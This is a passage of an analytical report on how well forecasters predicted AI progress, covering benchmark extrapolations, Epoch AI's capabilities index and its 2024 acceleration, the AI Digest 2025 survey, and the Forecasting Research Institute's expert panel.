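For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo from release date, then benchmark scores from Elo. This method came second in the backtest, but Elo ratings are available for nearly every leading model. Their low-elicitation forecast assumes the simple software they wrote to let a model run commands and edit files, with a limit of 50 messages. Their high-elicitation forecast uses the best publicly reported results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, with their simple setup and 62%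 with the best public one.

| Benchmark | January 2026, low | January 2026, high | Date of strong performance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench (computer security) | 55% | 66% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.73 | none | December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

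Strong performance here means 90% on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench with high elicitation, and a score of 1 on RE-Bench, which matches human experts.

Anthropic reported about 81% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, among the highest published scores at the time. That is about 6 points below the high forecast for January and 27 points above the low one. The high forecast is the fairer comparison because the low one is for a restricted setup that Anthropic did not use. The same method gives 90% by about March, so the shortfall from the high forecast equals three or four months of predicted progress on the logit scale.

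Pimpale and colleagues had fitted mostly older models and thought that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, might make their forecasts too low. Their SWE-bench Verified forecast was instead too high, possibly because they assumed a ceiling of 100%, but this is a single result on one benchmark and could also be noise. The RE-Bench forecast would be hard to prove wrong because its interval covers nearly eight years.

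### The change of slope in 2024

Reasoning models did change a broader trend. Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models that took different benchmarks on one scale. The method comes from Ho and colleagues, who fitted this equation to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ converts a logit back into a score. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. In effect, this extrapolates logits on all benchmarks at once, so the scale can keep rising after any one benchmark saturates. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

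A single index score doesn't capture everything about a model's abilities. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on coding and worse on images than their overall capability implied. The index is also built from benchmarks rather than real work. In November 2026, the two models at the top of the index fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real work tasks, according to its *Our latest work*.

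Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* used index scores from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 models that set a new record on release. The analysts fitted two straight lines joined at a bend, tried 5,000 dates for the bend, and chose the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

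Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the comparison needs a penalty for the extra flexibility. On the Akaike information criterion, a standard measure that includes such a penalty, the two-line model scored 43.6 and the single line 48.8, where lower is better. This makes the two-line model about 13.5 times better supported, or 5.7 times on a stricter criterion. The analysts then refitted both models to 2,000 random resamples of the data. The two-line model scored better in about 90% of them on the first criterion and 80% on the stricter one. The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date.

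That interval ends before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, although Epoch AI considers reasoning models the likely cause of the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted later data, mainly up to six months ahead. Separate lines for reasoning and other models did best overall on three of the four measures. Reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. The interval may end too early because it came from fitting two lines that must meet. Such a fit cannot include a jump, so it may have put the bend earlier to compensate.

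The fourth measure, an index made from a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The other three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models. Progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

### Why nobody could confirm it sooner

In the spring of 2024 progress seemed to have stalled. GPT-4 had set a record of 125.8 in March 2023, and nearly a year later the best score was 126.6. After the trend bent, the new line diverges from the old one by about 7 points a year. Epoch AI's measures of fit imply that record-setting models typically lie almost 3 points from the line, so the gap between the old and new trends takes about five months to match one typical deviation and ten months to match two. Only five models set records between the bend and the end of 2024, so forecasters had little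 evidence of the change.

Ho and colleagues simulated an acceleration to test how quickly their method would detect it. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the slope within two to three months. But it also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, so a detection only justified a closer look. When they ran the method on the real scores, they found a bend in April 2024, after which the slope was 1.95 times as steep, just short of the doubling they required. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a post about the same work, adds that real accelerations may be gradual, with no single bend.

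These false alarms could affect companies' safety policies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes that these policies use the index to measure the speed of AI progress. One of Anthropic's thresholds refers to a doubling of that speed, if AI's contribution to research plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

### Forecasting through a suspected change

A forecaster who suspects that a trend's slope has changed can keep the old slope, adopt the recent one or average them. Epoch AI's scores allow a rough backtest of all three. The old slope is 8.3 points a year, from a straight line through the record-setting models released before September 2024. The recent slope is the rise in the record over the year before the forecast. Each forecast starts from the best score on its date and extends one year ahead.

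| Date of forecast | Best score then | Old slope | Recent slope | Average | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2024 | 132.3 | 140.6 | 138.8 | 139.7 | 146.8 |
| 12 September 2024 | 136.4 | 144.7 | 147.1 | 145.9 | 150.0 |
| 17 December 2024 | 142.3 | 150.6 | 158.8 | 154.7 | 154.0 |

In June every forecast is far too low, and the recent slope is the worst because it still covers the slow year after GPT-4. By September the recent slope is the best, but it is still too low. In December the old slope is too low, the recent slope is too high because it includes the jump to o1, and the average is less than a point off. Averaging protects against overreacting to a jump, but it doesn't help until the change appears in the data. This test is also easier than real forecasting was, because nobody in 2024 had these exact numbers. Epoch AI launched the index later and refits all its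 scores as new results arrive.

A wider interval, from no progress to twice the old slope, would have contained the results on all three dates. It would have been nearly 17 points wide, though, and the choice of "twice" relies partly on hindsight. Still, a forecast made in June 2024 needed to allow for a change in the slope as well as for scatter around it.

Standard intervals often leave out the possibility that a trend will change slope. Ho and colleagues extrapolated capability to October 2028 at 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That interval describes uncertainty about a single unchanging line. Their own test for a bend gave slopes of 0.35 before it and 0.69 after, both outside the interval. The central estimate works like an average of the two slopes, which is reasonable. Over three years, 0.55 a year adds 1.65 units, while the two fitted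 slopes would add about 1.1 and 2.1.

The next change could also be a slowdown. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to the length of task that AI systems can complete, while others fit steady doubling. The two forecasts are nearly the same until about July 2026, after which the S-shaped one levels off. Backtests on earlier data could not have reliably shown which is more accurate, because the forecasts barely differ over that period.

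## The AI Digest survey of predictions for 2025

At the end of 2024, people who follow AI were arguing about whether progress had stalled. AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, asked its readers to forecast where several measures of AI would stand on 31 December 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents after filtering. The organisers found them through posts on X, a mailing list and personal networks.

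Five questions were about benchmarks related to AI research, four about whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models are, one about AI companies' revenue, and one about public concern. The survey gave respondents the best scores and latest figures the organisers knew of.

The respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected fast progress. Epoch AI, which analysed the results after the year ended, reports that 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and that 80% of those had five years or less. Half saw at least an even chance that machines could do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% saw at least an even chance by 2040. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. One might expect such a group to overestimate a single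 year's progress.

### Benchmark scores

The previous section described RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. OSWorld tests simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document, and FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The group's forecast is the median of the respondents' median forecasts, and errors are in percentage points except for RE-Bench.

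| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Error of forecast | Error of no-change rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 | +0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | +9.2 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 | +47 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 | +48.1 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 | +16.7 |

The respondents beat the no-change rule on all five benchmarks, though only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified. A trend rule is a harder test. The one Pimpale and colleagues used gave forecasts for January 2026 of 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench, assuming the best available software around the model. Those forecasts were almost the same as the survey's and missed in the same directions. The respondents did much better than the trend rule on RE-Bench, where it gave 0.73, although that figure assumed a simpler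 setup.

Some of the outcomes are less reliable than they appear. The RE-Bench result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks two other leading models might have scored higher if anyone had tested them. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the final score isn't strictly comparable with the starting one. A few respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the survey page's estimate of the highest possible average across the tasks.

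### How o3 changed the forecasts

About three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model with much higher reported scores. The announcement raised the best FrontierMath result from 2% to 24%, and the organisers updated the starting values on the survey page. The no-change rule in the table above uses the updated values. With the original values, its error would have been 38.7 points on FrontierMath and 25.9 on SWE-bench Verified, where the original starting score was 55%.

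According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard forecast before o3 was announced and 275 after. (AI Futures Project is a research group that forecasts AI, and two of its researchers helped run the survey.) On FrontierMath, the median forecast before the announcement was about 30 percentage points too low, and o3 exceeded it before the end of 2024. The median after the announcement was about 10 points too high. The overall median of 40% was almost exactly right, but it combined two groups that erred in opposite directions.

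Epoch AI describes the later forecasts as a slight overreaction to o3. On the logit scale, the revision was in reasonable proportion to the news, as the median rose by about 2.2 and the best score by 2.7. In percentage points, the median rose by about 40 and the best score by 22. The starting value of 24% was also too high for this question, because it came from OpenAI's own measurement. The survey used Epoch AI's tests for the outcome, and o3's best score in those was 18.7%.

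### Why Cybench and SWE-bench Verified missed

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. Epoch AI identifies two likely reasons for the low Cybench forecasts. Some respondents based their forecasts on how hard the benchmark seemed instead of extending its past trend. Many also expected companies not to publicize high scores, because a model that does well at hacking competitions invites scrutiny.

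Anthropic published a high score for Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third in the survey, notes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the model solved 32 of the 39 tasks Anthropic ran. The benchmark has 40 tasks, so the score would be 80% if the missing one counted as a failure.

On SWE-bench Verified, respondents who gave high forecasts argued that the tasks suited reasoning models and that companies were working hard to raise this score. Some added that benchmarks tend to saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch AI thinks all three arguments were broadly right and finds it puzzling that the score stopped at 80.9%. Faulty questions probably don't explain it, since an estimated 5% to 10% of the questions have errors, and the models Epoch AI tested had between them solved 87% of the problems at least once.

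In logits, the seven-point overshoot is about half the size of the 20-point miss on Cybench.

Outdated or mismatched starting values could account for much of these errors. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the Cybench record was 35%, but later learned that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. For SWE-bench Verified, the updated page showed o3's 71.7%, but OpenAI had counted the best of five attempts at each problem. The organisers decided to accept only single attempts, and the record under that rule was 62% in December 2024.

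The next table keeps each forecast's expected rise in logits but starts from the comparable value. For FrontierMath, it uses the median after o3.

| Benchmark | Start shown | Comparable start | Forecast | Forecast from comparable start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 62% | 88% | 83% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 45% | 62% | 71% | 82% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 18.7% | about 50% | about 42% | 40.7% |

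The three corrections nearly eliminate the forecast errors on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, and almost halve the error on Cybench. This is only a rough check, because it assumes that respondents added an expected rise to the number on the page. Some respondents clearly didn't use o3's score on SWE-bench Verified, since their explanations started from 55%.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025, made the same mistake. It also started from 72% and projected 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

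### Risk ratings and public concern

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, originally rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas. The survey asked for the probability that each rating would rise by the end of 2025. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for model autonomy, the ability to act and resist shutdown without human help. Both ratings rose from low to medium. The median for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats was 30%, and the organisers counted that rating as having risen too. OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion, from its framework in April 2025, so the 40% forecast for it had no outcome.

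The Brier scores for the three resolved questions are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to tell us much about the respondents' skill, and the forecast on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats accounts for nearly two thirds of the summed score.

On that question, many respondents argued that models would struggle to invent new weapons. But a model could also meet OpenAI's threshold by giving someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, and respondents underestimated how soon models would do so. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model released in December 2025, met that condition. The question was also hard to judge because OpenAI had redefined the area in April. In May the organisers expected to leave it unresolved.

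The survey measured public concern with Gallup's monthly poll asking Americans to name the country's most important problem. In late 2024, about 0.4% named computers or advancing technology. The median respondent forecast 2% for the end of 2025, and the outcome, averaged over several polls, was 0.625%. This was the only question with a numerical outcome on which predicting no change was more accurate than the median forecast, with an error of about a quarter of a percentage point compared with nearly 1.4 points. According to Planned Obsolescence, the December 2025 poll alone gave 1%, still half the forecast.

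Some respondents who forecast more than 5% expected job losses and worries about AI safety to push the subject up the list. Epoch AI suspects that most people gave the question little thought and picked a small round number. A rise from 0.4% to 2% is a fivefold increase in a measure that had barely moved.

### The revenue forecast

The survey asked forecasters to predict the combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The survey page gave $3.6 billion for OpenAI in August 2024, a projected $1 billion for Anthropic by the end of 2024 and $0.1 billion for xAI in November 2024, for a total of $4.7 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion.

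One possible explanation is that respondents forecast total revenue for 2025 instead of annualized revenue (December's revenue times twelve), which is higher when a company is growing. Of the 33 people who explained their answers, nine mentioned annualized revenue, two clearly meant the full year, and the rest were too vague to tell. Eli Lifland, one of the organisers, points out that the confusion would matter little to anyone who multiplied the revenue figures given in the survey by a growth factor, since those figures were already annualized. Cotra, who forecast about $17 billion, at first blamed a misreading but then realised that she had used this method.

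The starting value was a more serious problem, because OpenAI's figure was four months old by December. Epoch AI puts annualized revenue at the end of 2024 at about $5.5 billion for OpenAI and $0.9 billion for Anthropic, a total of $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, but revenue grew to $30.4 billion, about 4.8 times the starting value.

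The median forecast implies growth of 3.4 times from the $4.7 billion listed on the page. The same growth from the more current figure of $6.4 billion would give $21.8 billion. Measured in doublings, the forecast was 0.93 too low. The outdated starting value accounts for 0.45 of that, or about half, and the underestimate of growth accounts for the other 0.48.

The survey page also contained enough information for a higher forecast. It listed OpenAI's annualized revenue as $1.3 billion in October 2023 and $3.6 billion in August 2024, which is growth of about 3.4 times a year. At that rate, it would reach about $18 billion in December 2025. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $0.1 billion in September 2023 to $1 billion at the end of 2024, or about 6.3 times a year, which would bring it to $6.3 billion at the end of 2025. The total of about $25 billion is too low, but much closer to the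 actual figure than $16 billion.

The page also included OpenAI's projection that it would take in $11.6 billion in 2025. If its annualized revenue had risen in a straight line from $5.5 billion, it would have needed to reach nearly $18 billion by December to produce that total. OpenAI alone would then have exceeded the median forecast for all three companies combined. Respondents may have discounted the projection because a company that is raising money has reasons to be optimistic. Growth rates also usually fall as companies get bigger, so a forecast that extended past growth would have seemed aggressive at the time.

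The same question stayed open on Metaculus until the end of 2025, so forecasters there could keep revising their estimates. When only three people had answered, their estimate was $19.7 billion. Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) gives an estimate of $29.9 billion from 13 forecasters. That was nearly right, but these forecasters could wait for revenue reports published after the survey closed in January.

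### Trends, data and accuracy

Epoch AI attributes the pattern to respondents having better data to extrapolate for benchmarks than for real-world effects. The survey partly supports this. Respondents were usually close on benchmarks, where published scores gave them a starting point and some idea of how fast scores were rising. They did worse on the spread of dangerous capabilities and on public concern, where they had little more than a rating scale or a nearly flat series of polls.

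OpenAI's revenue had a longer published record than scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark less than two months old when o3 came out, yet respondents forecast revenue well below its trend. They also forecast a sharp rise in public concern without a trend to support it. The amount of data seems to matter less than whether forecasters use the trend they have, though this conclusion is tentative because it rests on eleven questions from a single year.

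Some respondents also gave 80% intervals, ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. The result fell within 87% of these intervals on SWE-bench Verified, 70% on Cybench and 58% on revenue. The average over the seven questions with numerical answers was about 77%, close to the 80% expected of calibrated forecasters. But everyone was forecasting the same outcomes, so one surprise makes many intervals miss together. Although 111 to 149 people gave valid intervals on each question, their calibration was tested on only seven outcomes.

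The benchmark results are also weak evidence of when human-level AI will arrive. The AI Futures Project notes that accurate benchmark forecasts from a group with a median date of 2030 would naively suggest that progress is on track for that date. But respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted benchmark scores slightly more accurately than those who expected it sooner, and the difference was small enough to be chance. Many people with later dates also expect benchmark scores to rise quickly, but think high scores are a poor guide to how much useful work AI can do.

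### The survey for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey that closed on 25 January 2026. It asked again about benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion, and added questions on uplift, or how much AI helps its users. It also asked how quickly the length of software tasks that AI can complete would double during 2026, as measured by METR, which tests AI systems. An outdated starting value affects a forecast of a growth rate less than a forecast of a level.

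The Manifold market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* uses the same question and resolution rules as the survey. Its bettors, who use play money, gave a 53% chance to a doubling time under four months and a 5% chance to one over seven months. The survey's respondents are a different group, and their forecasts may differ.

Revenue has again grown faster than the previous year's rule of thumb, under which it would triple from its 2025 total to about $91 billion in December 2026. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July, close to the $110 billion that Cotra forecast in January for all three companies at the end of the year. The best FrontierMath score also rose, from about 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026.

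The two companies' combined revenue has become harder to interpret, though. When customers buy access through a cloud provider, OpenAI records only its share of the payment, while Anthropic records the full price, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. If those customers moved spending from OpenAI to Anthropic, the combined figure would rise even if they spent no more in total.

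## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2025 to 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, recruits more selectively for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) than AI Digest did, and it questions the same people repeatedly. It started the panel in June 2025, asking five or six questions roughly once a month, and plans to run it for at least three years.

### Who answers and how the institute combines the answers

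*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts answered at least one of the first three surveys, or waves. They include 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public also take part. The institute wanted experts a policymaker would be likely to consult, so it invited highly cited AI researchers, economists who study technology, and staff of AI companies and think tanks.

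Respondents differed from invitees. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, compared with 14% of invitees. Employees of leading AI companies made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents. The institute weights the answers to match the invitation list, which hardly changes its main results. But weighting corrects only for traits that the institute recorded. If the company employees who expect the fastest progress also have the least time for surveys, giving their colleagues' answers more weight won't correct for the missing views.

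Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters $1,000, plus prizes for accurate forecasts and for good written explanations. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spends 90.

For most quantities, each panellist gives a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. The group's forecast is the median of the panellists' 50th percentiles. When panellists divide 100% among several outcomes, the institute reports averages instead, because medians may not add up to 100%.

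The institute measures how uncertain individual panel members are and how much they disagree, neither of which a group median shows. It combines all the individual distributions into one and splits its variance into two parts. The average variance of the individual forecasts measures uncertainty, and the variance between them measures disagreement. Across the first three waves, the two parts were almost equal. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, but the middle half of the combined distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%.

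Asking the same people again matters because a group's average forecast can change even if nobody's opinion does. Suppose 50 experts expect a score of 20% and 50 expect 40%, for an average of 30%. If 20 people from the lower group drop out, the average rises to 32.5%. Dropout of this size is realistic, since 23% fewer experts completed LEAP's second wave than its first. When the same people answer both times, an analyst can subtract each person's old forecast from the new one to get that person's revision. The analyst can also check whether individuals overreact while their average underreacts, as Bordalo and colleagues found among economists.

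### One question, nine months apart

The first question the institute repeated was about AI's impact on society by 2040. It uses forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by importance. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("of the century"), agriculture at level 9 ("of the millennium") and the rise of humans at level 10. Each panellist divides 100% probability among the levels, which gives an expected level for that person.

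The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from the first wave, in summer 2025, with answers from the eighth, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The figures for experts and superforecasters come from the 264 people who answered in both waves.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
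| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Most individual answers changed little. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than that and 11% fell by more. One level is a large difference, though, since it separates credit cards from electricity. Opinions about the most likely level changed more. The share of experts who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved from level 7 to level 8.

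The superforecasters closed about half of their gap with the experts, from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level. This fits the idea that superforecasters start closer to the status quo and catch up later, but it would also happen if both groups were converging on the same published information.

Surprising news can justify the upward revisions, so they don't show that the panel was too slow in 2025. All 264 people saw the same news over those nine months, which makes their revisions closer to one observation than to 264. Only the outcome in 2040 can show how far the forecasts were too high or too low, and even then people may disagree about whether AI's impact was more like that of electricity or agriculture.

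It is also unclear how much the panel's answers should have changed. AI systems exceeded many of its near-term forecasts in this period, but someone who already expected AI to be as important as electricity by 2040 need not revise that view because AI systems passed a mathematics benchmark in 2026 instead of 2029.

### Forecasts that events overtook

Several of the panel's forecasts looked too low long before their target dates. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, collected some of the table's figures in October 2026.

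| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by 2030 (median expert) | 33% or 53%, depending on the source |
| 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert) | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
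| Share of work that AI assists | 4% by the end of 2025 (most panellists) | 5.7% |

On FrontierMath, 23% of experts expected a score of at least 90% by 2030, the level the institute counts as saturation. The public's median forecast was 50%. Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and says he expected more progress than most. The AI Digest respondents, an informal group of readers who answered at least five months before he joined the panel, had forecast 40% for the end of 2025. Their higher forecast may be partly due to the overly high starting figure on AI Digest's page.

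LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of difficult programming problems that adds new problem sets over time. In the fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the benchmark's hard problems. GPT-5.2 then scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Scores on later sets may be lower, but the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or more. The median forecast for 2026 was therefore already too low when the year began, and the median forecast for 2030 was 33%.

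This set contains only 15 hard problems, so scores on it are noisy. A model that solves a third of such problems on average would typically score about 12 percentage points above or below that on any one set of 15. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that when the panel answered, the four leading models had each solved only one problem, and three different problems between them. The median forecast of 14% was equivalent to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five.

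Todd puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025, while he had forecast 23% for the end of 2026. He doesn't name the problem set. Eight correct answers out of 15 would give 53%, so he may be using a set of the same size from another quarter, or a stronger result on the same set. The experts' forecast was too low in either case, by 1.2 doublings if the result was 33% and by 1.9 if it was 53%.

An AI system's 80% time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. The best measured value was 1.5 hours when the survey's eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That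 exceeded the public's median and was 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left. Todd, who forecast about 6 hours, thinks he is on track.

The panel's longer forecasts implied a sharp slowdown. Growth from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December implies a doubling about every seven months. But the median expert did not expect the horizon to reach 8 hours until 2030, which implies a doubling every two and a half to three years after 2026. The superforecasters' date was 2028. The LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts show a similar slowdown. The median expert expected the score to double within about a year, then to take four more years to rise from 14% to 33%. These comparisons are rough, because the median forecaster may be a different person on each question, and people often answer differently when asked for a date instead of a level.

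The forecast of AI use at work is a less clear miss. Panellists forecast 4% of US working hours by the end of 2025, and the outcome was 5.7%. According to Murphy and colleagues, panellists saw a baseline of 2%, which came from an early version of a study. The revised study gives a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The forecast doubled the baseline panellists saw, but doubling 4.1% would have given 8.2%. Panellists may therefore have overestimated how quickly AI use would grow and still forecast too low a level. The revised range is so wide that this is uncertain, but as in the AI Digest survey, an outdated starting value could account for much of the error.

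### Todd's scorecard

Todd compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself with about 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did better but were still too slow. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they say will happen in six months tends to happen in six to 18 months. That rule is forgiving, because it covers both predictions that were exactly right and events that took three times as long as predicted.

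Which groups forecast faster progress also varies by question. On the 80% time horizon, the superforecasters forecast slightly faster progress than the experts for 2026 and expected the horizon to reach 8 hours two years sooner.

In March 2025, Todd published an essay arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, which listed the figures that existing trends would reach by the end of 2026 if they continued. They weren't formal forecasts, but he counts about three as on track and three or four as too low. He also scores five forecasts he made for the panel. Three results are inside his intervals or seem likely to be, while his forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were much too low. He may have been too optimistic about revenue, since his median for leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, more than twice what OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached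 by July.

He gives two reasons for his misses. The first is that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to the old rate. His forecasts were often halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued. He had also given too little weight to further acceleration. On Epoch AI's index, a forecaster who assumes the average of the old and new rates falls 5.4 points behind in 18 months if the faster trend lasts. Taking the average was still defensible, since it did best in the backtest from December 2024.

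The second reason is that Todd thought about benchmark scores in percentage points. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, but he treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. At scores this low, the two larger rises are also nearly equal on the logit scale, at about 0.7 and 0.8. Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

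Mathematics produced the largest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem comparable to a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. Mathematicians had solved only one of these seven famous problems when OpenAI announced a solution to another in September 2026, though confirming it may take several years. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. If the proof holds, his Brier score on that question is 0.86. The panel's median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. That forecast looks much better, but it allowed 13 more years.

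Todd states no rule for which forecasts he included. He started from his own essay and panel answers, then added forecasts he could already compare with results, such as those on revenue. This method favours questions on which people were too low. A forecast of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, for example, could be shown to be too low in 2026, but not too high until 2030. Some of the panel's other forecasts may turn out to be too high, such as the median expert's forecast that self-driving cars will provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, but a shortfall would not be clear for years.

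In its analysis of Metaculus's predictions, Open Philanthropy found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, counts of publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Todd mentions that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects from AI on GDP or employment yet.

Some groups did not forecast too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the AI Digest respondents were mostly accurate about 2025 on similar benchmarks. High benchmark scores may also overstate how much useful work AI can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI systems complete much shorter tasks in real research than METR's measurements imply. If he is right, forecasters who underestimated METR's time horizon may have been closer to the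 length of tasks that AI can complete in real work. Todd's scorecard is therefore good evidence that the panel underestimated benchmark scores and AI revenue, but much weaker evidence that it underestimated AI progress in general.

### The dispute over the scenario question

Panellists in the first wave read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They forecast what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at that date, choose each description as the best match. Experts' average forecasts were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid. Murphy and colleagues first reported these figures as probabilities, which made it seem that experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance.

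Yarrow Bouchard objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that the slowest scenario, in which household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, was already demanding. Metaculus users, who tend to expect fast progress, gave a median date of mid-2032 for a reliable general household robot. Bouchard thought the chance of reaching the scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 was well below one in 1,000. Panellists had no slower option, and calling this scenario slow may have led them to expect more progress than they otherwise would have.

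One of the report's authors replied that the question asked for the best match, so the slow option also covered anything slower, and agreed that the report should have said "best match". Unlike Bouchard, some panellists thought that AI had already reached the slow scenario. Asking for the best match is defensible as a rough sorting of opinion, but it means that the 28% combines people who expected almost no progress with people who expected a good deal.

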